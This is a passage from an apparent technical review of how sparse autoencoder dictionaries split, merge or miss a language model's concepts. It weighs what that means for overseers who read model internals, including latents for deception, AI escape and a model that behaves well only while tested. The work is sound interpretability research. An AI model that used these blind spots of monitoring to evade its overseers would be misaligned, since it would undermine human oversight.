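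The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak. Suppose the frequencies fall as 1/*i*², so that the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. The sum is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and even if *C* were as low as 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of only the √*m* most common atoms, which is 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 latents and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share.

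A third theorem deals with hierarchies, where a specific atom such as *robin* never occurs without a general one such as *bird*. It covers families with one general atom and two specific ones, exactly one of which is present whenever the general atom is. If a family is common enough, the dictionary has a latent that is active on nearly the same inputs as the general atom, and one for each specific atom. The latents' directions may differ from the atoms' directions, but when a latent is active matters more to an overseer who wants to know when *bird* is present.

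This result is consistent with the earlier proof that absorption lowers the loss, because the two assume different strengths. In that proof, a robin always has the same amount of *bird* and *robin*, so the bird latent can subtract one from the other and reach zero. In the hierarchical theorem, *robin* is sometimes stronger than *bird*. The bird latent would then need a negative strength, which SAEs don't allow. The researchers had help from AI with the proofs and provide computer-checked versions in the formal language Lean.

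### From molecules to atoms

If common atoms come first and stay, splitting needs another explanation. Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries contain *molecules*, latents whose directions combine several atoms. Suppose a model has atoms for *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. If a dictionary has room for only one latent for this family, the best one is mostly *pet* with a little *dog* and *cat*, and it is active on all pets. With room for two, the best pair is *pet + dog* and *pet + cat*, so no latent covers pets in general. With room for three, the dictionary can have all three atoms, and the general latent returns.

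The number of active latents can have the same effect. Describing a dog with *pet* and *dog* takes two latents, while *pet + dog* takes one, so a tight limit favours the molecules even in a large dictionary. In the made-up taxonomy of furniture and vehicles, a dictionary of narrow latents did better for this reason. But a Top-K SAE isn't penalised for using latents up to its limit, so if the limit is high enough, it can keep a latent for chairs in general.

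Molecules could also explain latents that mix loosely related things. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on the word "transform", on the Transformers toys and films, on electrical transformers and on geometric transformations. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for these.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-based Nemotron. These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers trained Top-K SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts. They used more active latents in larger SAEs, from 32 in the smallest ones to 128 in the two largest.

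If large dictionaries keep common atoms, many latents from a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. At size 4,096, 73% of Gemini latents and 69% of Nemotron latents had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing activation patterns instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, especially in the larger dictionaries. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrow ones, whereas in ordinary clustering, all clusters became smaller as their number grew.

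The Gemini results at three sizes also show how persistence relates to the random seed and to sparsity:

| Size of the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE | Matched in every larger SAE, starting from an SAE with 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

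At 32,768 latents, fewer than half persist, although there are only two larger dictionaries to match. But only 54.5% would match even after retraining at the same size, so most of the loss could come from the instability that Paulo and Belrose found rather than from growth. The comparison is rough because a larger dictionary also offers more candidates for a match.

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. When dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text were compared in pairs, between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave at most 15% and usually about 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, and one contained all the others, so the upper end of the SAE range may partly reflect shared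 data, although principal component analysis found far fewer matches with the same overlap.

To test the last prediction, the researchers looked for known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, countries within continents, and the ranks of biological classification from kingdom to genus. They measured how well the best single latent picked out each category. For broad and narrow categories alike, the average F1 score at each level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for pairs in which a broader latent is usually active when a narrower one is. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane.

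In the Gemini dictionaries, the latent for words beginning with *a* declined and came back, as the theory of molecules predicts. These are its recalls for words with four different openings:

| Size of the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general one on most of those words. At 131,072, the narrow latents remained, but the general one was active as well.

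The decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest ones. This supports the idea that overly tight sparsity causes splitting, but it weakens the evidence that a larger dictionary brings the general latent back. In the main experiment, the larger dictionaries in which the general latent returned also had four times as many active latents as the 2,048-latent dictionary, so the extra active latents alone may have restored it.

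The analysis of molecules also has a built-in limitation, because Peng and colleagues used the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms and described smaller dictionaries in terms of them. By that method, the largest dictionary consists entirely of atoms, even if a dictionary ten times its size would split them again. A better sign is that latents for different openings became less alike. The median similarity between their directions fell from 0.14 in the dictionary of 32,768 to 0.01 in the largest, as expected if the latents no longer share a general *a* component. The number of active latents also doubled between those two dictionaries.

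### How far the two sides conflict

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Leask and colleagues kept L0 near 40 while the dictionary grew more than a hundredfold, and Peng and colleagues expect composites under those conditions. Peng and colleagues also predict that Anthropic's very large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse, and that the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz resemble each other because both contain a San Francisco atom. Whether features get finer without end therefore seems to depend at least as much on how many latents may be active at once as on how many the dictionary contains.

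However, allowing more active latents lowered persistence at all three sizes in the Gemini table, and at two of the three for Nemotron. Paulo and Belrose found that it also made dictionaries less repeatable across seeds. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who saw the share of unstable latents rise from 5% with 32 active latents to 12% with 80. An overseer who relaxes sparsity to keep a general latent may therefore end up with a dictionary that another team can't reproduce. In theory, there is a correct number of active latents, *K*, and both too few and too many do harm. But nobody knows *K* for a real model, and it may differ between inputs.

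The evidence for atoms comes from text embeddings, but most of the evidence against them comes from the inner layers of language models. An embedding summarises a finished text, and developers train embedding models to place texts with related content close together, which may favour distinct topics such as food and music. An inner layer has a separate activation for every token and also helps predict the next word. Overseers mostly want to read inner layers, because that is where a model would represent a plan before acting on it. Peng and colleagues leave testing for atoms in inner layers to future work.

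Counts of matching latents also need care, because a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions. In the dictionary of 2,048, the direction of the declining *a* latent was still about 92% the *a* atom, well above the threshold, so it would count as the same latent. But it missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", which would make it nearly useless to an overseer relying on it to find words that begin with *a*. The comparison by patterns of activation is stricter in this respect, and it gave lower persistence for both models at size 4,096.

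The theory's assumptions are another weak point. It requires features to account for the activations completely, but SAEs always leave some error, and in the two clouds of Makelov and colleagues, unstructured variation made splitting worthwhile. It also requires training to come close to the best possible dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 attempts to recover a known dictionary from artificial activations in which some features occurred only together with others. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but not one recovered the whole dictionary. Theory predicts that the best sparse dictionary would merge the linked features into joint latents, but the SAEs didn't do that either. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies. The results don't refute the recovery principle, though, because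 an almost perfect reconstruction can still have many times the lowest possible error.

A latent that appears at every dictionary size, and with every seed and training text, may still not match a human category. The recovery principle ranks atoms by how common they are, while people's preferred categories depend on how many attributes their members share. For example, latents for words beginning with "ab" can be perfectly stable, but people rarely sort words that way. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and models may arrive at the same concepts because both describe the world sparsely, noting that very different languages have words for many of the same things. As evidence that models converge, they report that about 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, or about 8% of it, had a close match in the Nemotron one. Both models, however, learned from human writing. None of these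 experiments compared the latents with how people sort examples.

Stability can still help an overseer test whether a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for the SAEs' latents could still score well, but hardly any of the latents reappeared with a new seed.

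## Which concepts do dictionaries merge or leave out?

When a dictionary splits a concept into several latents, an overseer can try to recombine them, but a concept that never gets its own latent is harder to recover. Part of it may end up in a latent for something else, or it may be missing from the reconstruction.

### Two concepts and one latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with a single latent trained on activations built from two features. Suppose the features are *bird* and *robin*, with perpendicular directions of length one. On 30% of inputs there is some other bird, so only the bird direction is present. On 10% there is a robin, so both directions are present. A latent that points exactly in the bird direction reconstructs the other birds perfectly but misses the robin part of every robin, for an average squared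 error of 0.1. If the latent turns by an angle θ towards the robin direction, in both the encoder and the decoder, the average error becomes

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The left term is the new error on other birds, and the right term is the error that remains on robins. Their total is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.070, so the best single latent is *bird* plus about 0.3 of *robin*. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. In one SAE they trained, the two kinds of input had frequencies of 20% and 5%, and the smaller component was about a quarter of the larger one. The same calculation gives 0.24 for those frequencies. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the latent is active on robins either way.

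The mixed latent still activates on all birds and nothing else, so its precision and recall for *bird* are perfect. But it activates about 30% more strongly on robins, so a label based on its strongest examples may be too narrow.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy between features. When two features merely tended to occur together, the latent included part of the second one, unless the sparsity penalty was strong. When they tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative part of the second one, whatever the penalty. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in smaller dictionaries, while absorption comes from the pressure towards sparsity and gets worse in larger ones, so an overseer can't avoid both by changing the dictionary size. The molecules described by Peng and colleagues are similar mixtures.

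Whether a dictionary merges a concept or leaves it out depends on what the concept occurs with. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal dictionary with a latent for dogs and none for labradors has to mix the labrador direction into the dog latent. The reconstruction can leave out a feature that varies widely while the dictionary's latents are inactive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, no dictionary can reliably separate them by reconstruction alone.

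To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent's direction had included part of a concept that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and was still above zero at 65,536.

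In one test, a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent was active on links to CSS stylesheets, the files that set a web page's appearance. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The "rel" latent had apparently been covering part of the narrower concept of a stylesheet link.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a model can itself merge correlated features. A dictionary latent that merges the same features then describes the model correctly, even if people would separate the two concepts. Telling whether a merger comes from the model or only from the dictionary takes evidence about both.

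### Too few active latents

A dictionary can also merge concepts when it has enough latents but too few are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in part of the feature correlated with them.

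When the correlations were negative, the latents included negative amounts of the correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of *Harry Potter*, because the two rarely occur together. Such a component has no obvious meaning, and an overseer is unlikely to guess it from the latent's label.

In a larger test, with 50 features and an average of 11 present, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary. Too high an L0 also made some latents mix features, but many remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. An SAE that began training with too high an L0 recovered when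 the researchers lowered it to the right value, but one that began with too low an L0 did not fully recover.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging it by the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should be similar. In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few latents to recognise labelled concepts also did best near 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

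The measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one, since it hardly changed over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. There may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The latents for first letters in the same model did best at an L0 well below 200. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found that L0 trades precision against recall in much larger artificial datasets.

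### How common a concept has to be

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts missing from their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

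"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined which concepts get a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. It compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In all four categories, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent was always slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million latents in use, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in that many tokens to have an even chance. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents in use. The full dictionary would have to be larger still, because some latents go unused. For this reason, the largest dictionary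 was eight times the size of the middle one but reached concepts only about four times as rare.

The rule comes from concrete things with distinctive one-word names, and nobody knows how well it applies to deception. Several latents can also jointly represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

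*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains why dictionaries cover common concepts first. If each concept needs exactly one latent, a latent reduces the average loss in proportion to how often its concept occurs. The best dictionary of *N* latents therefore covers the *N* most common concepts.

Concepts that form a continuous shape, such as a circle, can upset this order, because each extra latent may improve their reconstruction a little more. Suppose such a concept occurs on one token in 100, and its error on those tokens is 1/√*n* with *n* latents. Its thousandth latent lowers the average error by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The first latent for a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens lowers it by at most 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the common concept gets the latent. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single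 such concept took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they varied the strength of an artificial circular feature, as may happen in real models, extra latents soon stopped helping.

Results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a dictionary can lack rare concepts even when it has room for them. The researchers generated activations from 3,200 known features, some thousands of times as common as others, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but the Top-K SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, and nearly all of these were among the most common. The features were random directions packed into only 100 dimensions, which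 may be harder to separate than those of a real model.

The same pattern appears in images. Klotz and colleagues looked for the latent that best matched the attribute "purple underparts" in bird photographs. None of the four images they retrieved with that latent showed purple underparts.

Because of this dependence on frequency, a single dictionary can be too fine for common topics and too coarse for rare ones. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven. Yet the largest still had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs. An overseer might therefore have to combine eleven latents to follow one topic and have none for another. A larger dictionary would cover some of the missing boroughs but might also split San Francisco further.

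### What remains in the error

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the error, the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether this error is just noise. For SAEs trained on Gemma and Llama models, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. The average R² was between 0.15 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect prediction. We would expect the error to be predictable in this way if the dictionary lacked some features, because each missing feature has a fixed direction that a linear map can detect.

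In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size at a given L0. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part also had less interpretable latents. Engels and colleagues infer that the concepts a larger dictionary could still learn are mostly in the predictable part. The rest may come from the SAE itself, or from structure too dense for any sparse code. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of *m* latents as

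$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that part of the activation can't be captured. But larger dictionaries made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so if an overseer can't make sense of a passage, a larger dictionary may not help much.

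Work since 2025 has found that some of the missing structure belongs to specialised subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that, on clinical text, the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope left more linearly predictable error than SAEs trained on clinical text did. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes training a second SAE on the errors that a general one makes in a particular field, which adds latents without changing the existing ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that SAEs trained on web text left useful structure in the error when applied to computer code. The clearest cases involved latents that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web text. Few people would think to check how a dictionary handles indentation, although it matters in some programming languages.

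The size of the error doesn't show how much it matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a model's representation of a concept into a small component linked to the words the model might say next, and a remainder. The small component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same component of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A dictionary could therefore account for 90% of the variance and still miss this component, though the experiment doesn't show that SAEs do miss it. In another study in the survey, researchers traced how a model's input influenced its output through a dictionary of 10 million latents. By their measure, 39% of the influence passed through the error, which has no labels for an overseer to read.

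### Are dangerous concepts rare?

If the frequency rule holds for safety-relevant concepts, an overseer needs to know how often they occur in the training text, but there seems to be no published count. Indirect evidence suggests that broad concepts are common enough to have latents. Even the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for secrecy, honesty and an AI that escapes human control. Templeton and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the training text includes many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots.

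Their examples of more specific dangers, such as biological weapons and "treacherous turns", come from the largest dictionary. This is only weak evidence that specific dangers are rarer, because they don't report whether the smaller dictionaries lacked these latents. The treacherous-turn latent is also broader than its name suggests. Its examples include a company that changes its behaviour once a takeover is complete, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. An overseer may need a much narrower concept that people had little reason to write about until recently, such as a model that behaves well only while it believes it is being tested.

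The SAEs' training data also contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. Anything specific to an assistant's behaviour would be rarer in that data than in actual use, which is one reason to train dictionaries on whole conversation turns. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the model's training data or in the SAE's, because the two were so similar. The results on clinical text suggest the SAE's data matters at least in part. If so, an overseer could add examples of a rare danger to that data and get a latent for it without training a dictionary of a billion latents. But this works only for dangers the overseer already knows about, and much of the appeal of unsupervised learning is that it might reveal unknown ones.

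## Do learned features draw different category boundaries from people?

A dictionary can have latents for every common subject and still group things differently from people. For example, the made-up latent for winged things includes aeroplanes and leaves out penguins. How many such latents to expect depends partly on whether models share people's concepts, and AI safety researchers have started from opposite positions on that question.

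### Two expectations

The optimistic view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since 2021. It starts from the claim that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it, and that a short summary captures the details that do. An astronomer predicting where a planet will be next year needs its position, speed and mass, but not the arrangement of its rocks. Any capable learner would benefit from the same summaries, so very different minds should arrive at many of the same concepts, including the ones people use every day.

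In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu consider the possibility that an AI system's concepts differ from people's. They imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, since a thief could have tampered with the camera. If some part of the system's internal model stands for the diamond, they can try to find that part. But a very capable system might describe the vault in terms that people don't have, a difference called *ontology mismatch*. Someone would then have to work out which states of its model count as "the diamond is in the vault", which is the *ontology identification* problem. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even if there were a mismatch, though they don't predict that there will be one.

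The same disagreement exists about latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) contrasts the natural abstraction hypothesis with a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, who see no principled reason why people should be able to interpret the latents of an SAE. Both views are about models, but an overseer reads a dictionary. A latent that matches no human category could reflect a strange concept in the model, or a familiar concept that the dictionary has split.

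### Boundaries and typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models group words as people do. It combines three classic psychology datasets, two of them by Rosch. Together, the datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is. In the clothing category, for example, people rated a dress as typical and a sticking plaster as atypical.

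For each of more than 40 models, the researchers used k-means to cluster the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes for the items. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that represent words before the model has processed any context, and about 0.55 for vectors from each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that learn one fixed vector per word from the words around it, came close to the modern models.

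Models recover much of where people draw category boundaries. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it's a weak test, because every model learned from text written by people who already had these categories. The test also shows little about granularity, because k-means needs the number of clusters as an input, and Shani and colleagues set it to the number of human categories. Many of those categories, such as furniture and fruit, are superordinate. The models can separate furniture from fruit when the number of clusters is set this way, but the test doesn't show what level of category would emerge otherwise.

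The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these rankings with people's. With the initial word vectors, the correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was even lower in the layers that best separated categories.

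This measure assumes that the vector for the word "bird" lies near the centre of the vectors for particular birds, which may not be true because people also use the word in phrases like "bird flu" and "early bird". Tests of models' behaviour have given more human-like results. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) reports that earlier studies generally found typicality effects in language models, and that the effects were stronger in models trained on images as well as text. A model may therefore have information about typicality that the similarity of two vectors doesn't reveal.

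### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues also argue that models and people organise concepts for different ends. They score a set of categories with a formula from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much detail a compressed message loses:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

Here *I(X;C)* is the number of bits an item's category provides about which item it is. With *K* categories of equal size, *I(X;C)* is log₂ *K*. *D*, the distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its category. A low total means a few compact categories cover the items. The researchers set β, the weight on distortion, to 1.

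The eight kinds of furniture and vehicle from the made-up taxonomy show how the formula works:

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 3.625 | 3.625 |
| Furniture and vehicles | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Chairs, tables, cars and buses | 2 | 0.5 | **2.5** |
| Eight separate kinds | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Four pairs, each with one kind of furniture and one kind of vehicle | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

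Unlike the SAE loss, this formula has a minimum at the basic level, though only for some values of β. If β were above 2, the eight separate kinds would score best. The grouping in the last row could suit someone moving abroad who will sell the kitchen tables and the sports cars and has a different plan for each of the other pairs. It is a sensible way to divide the objects, but it gets the worst score in the table.

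On the real data, human categories scored worse than the models' clusters for every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but richer in meaning.

But this result was almost inevitable, because *D* measures distances between the model's vectors and k-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small. The human categories were judged by the same distances without being fitted to them. In their study of colour naming, Zaslavsky and colleagues instead based their calculation on how people perceive colours, and found that human categories were close to the theoretical limit.

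The formula also leaves out what the categories are for. Shani and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck, a method that normally measures how much information a category gives about another variable of interest. They had no such variable, so they used compactness instead. They suggest that human categories serve flexible generalisation and causal reasoning rather than compactness. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Nor did they find that models with better scores were more capable, since the correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, too weak to support a link. The inefficiency of human categories is therefore poor evidence of a human failing. It mostly confirms that people don't group things exactly as the models' vectors do, which was already clear from the scores of around 0.5 for category boundaries.

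### Do latents come closer to human categories?

Shani and colleagues used whole vectors, which people can't interpret. If a dictionary breaks the vectors into meaningful parts, comparing those parts might match human judgement more closely. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using the same items and eight models. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on it. They calculated the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If "robin" and "sparrow" each activate 50 latents and share 25 of them, their similarity is 25/75, or a third.

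The table shows the agreement with human categories in the best layer of each Gemma 3 model, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The SAEs are the least sparse of the three kinds tested, with a target L0 of about 60 to 150.

| Gemma 3 model | Raw activations | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | **0.471** | 0.421 | 0.463 |
| 1 billion | **0.488** | 0.456 | 0.470 |
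| 4 billion | 0.438 | **0.466** | 0.432 |
| 12 billion | 0.441 | **0.461** | 0.409 |
| 27 billion | 0.397 | 0.439 | **0.444** |

Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents recover human categories no better than raw activations do. Their main text focuses on the smallest model, where the raw activations are ahead. In the three largest Gemma models, at least one SAE is slightly ahead, though this comparison favours the SAEs because it picks the best of several. In the other three models (GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), the raw activations are ahead, by 0.429 to 0.297 for Llama. Overall, the SAEs neither add nor destroy much human structure.

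Making the dictionary sixteen times larger improved agreement in three Gemma models and reduced it in two. Sparsity had a more consistent effect. In all ten combinations of model and dictionary size, the SAE with the most active latents came closest to the human categories. This may be another drawback of making SAEs too sparse, but overlap is also a cruder measure when each word activates only ten or twenty latents.

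Agreement also depends on the method. For word vectors without context, Bolik and colleagues found scores of only about 0.1. They call this consistent with the earlier study, which reported 0.45. They used a different clustering algorithm and some different models, and either could have contributed to the gap.

The correlation between overlap and human typicality ratings was near zero in most categories, and raw activations did no better. The rankings from latents partly agreed with those from raw activations in the same layer, so the dictionaries seem to have inherited their similarity structure from the model.

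Overlap is an especially unpromising way to look for typicality because it ignores how strongly each latent is active. If a bird latent had a strength of 5 on robins and 1 on penguins, that would look a lot like human typicality, but the overlap measure would treat the two the same. It also gives latents for spelling or grammar as much weight as latents related to birds. The experiment shows that the set of active latents isn't a good guide to typicality, but a single well-chosen latent might still be.

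### The yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues then asked how adding an adjective affects a noun's latents. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents worked like a list of an object's properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some more for "yellow". SAEs trained on artificial activations built from independent features mostly behaved this way.

In the language models' SAEs, many of the latents active on a noun switched off when adjectives were added. The researchers wrote 200 chains, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They looked only at latents active on the noun itself. In the smallest Gemma model, between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the bare noun were typically inactive once it had adjectives. The share lost was greater in deeper layers, where one adjective switched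 off about half of the latents in most of the models. Going from one adjective to five raised the loss by roughly 20 percentage points.

Absorption could cause such losses, but SAEs designed to reduce it lost about as many latents as other SAEs. Another possible explanation is that the direction for "yellow" happens to interfere with those for "shovel". When the researchers added random latent directions to the activations, they reproduced losses of a similar size in some layers, but not the increase with depth.

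Many of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% had been, usually on the noun. When these latents became inactive, their scores on the noun were close to zero in about 80% of cases and seldom strongly negative. They had only dropped below their thresholds at the point where the researchers looked, and the model's activations apparently didn't contradict the idea of a shovel.

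An overseer who noted which latents respond to "nerve agent" shouldn't expect the same set to respond to "odourless nerve agent". The loss rate counts every latent on the noun equally, so it doesn't measure whether the most useful one would stay active. Some latents should switch off when an adjective is added, such as one that detects a noun directly after "a". The study had no human participants, so the claim that the concept stays the same rests on the researchers' judgement, though few people would disagree about yellow shovels.

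### Concepts that form curves

Some human concepts are continuous scales rather than separate categories. People divide temperature into cold, warm and hot, for example, but still see these as related. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, years and colours as smooth curves or surfaces in activation space, with similar values close together. These shapes affect what the model writes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the "Wednesday" region to the "Thursday" region, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

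An SAE can cover such a shape with a few shared latents or with a separate latent for each part. The researchers trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*. Many latents each covered part of a shape, their ranges overlapped, and reconstructing the whole shape took far more latents than the shape had dimensions.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own study, describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature curve and another for extreme heat at the other end. These are reasonable categories, and people also divide scales into ranges. The division of years is less like ours. Most of the SAEs had latents that were active on years with the same last digit, alongside others that carried information about the decade. A person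 would usually group 1987 with 1988, but a last-digit latent groups it with 1977 and 1997. The model itself represents the years in order, so the departure from the human arrangement comes from the dictionary.

An overseer could try to put the fragments back together. Directions are a poor guide, because latents for neighbouring parts of a curve needn't point the same way. The researchers instead modelled which latents are active together:

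$$\log p(a) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

Here *p(a)* is the probability of a pattern of active and inactive latents. Each *aᵢ* is 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and *bᵢ* accounts for how often the latent is active. After allowing for all the other latents, *wᵢⱼ* is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. A large positive or negative *wᵢⱼ* suggests that the two latents belong to the same shape. For example, the latents for cold and extreme heat are rarely active together because they are opposite ends of one scale.

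This method recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found one nobody had been looking for, which tracks how much measurement error a scientific text describes. The researchers still call such regrouping a workaround, because one latent can be part of several shapes and blur the boundaries between them.

### Contradictions that point to a missing concept

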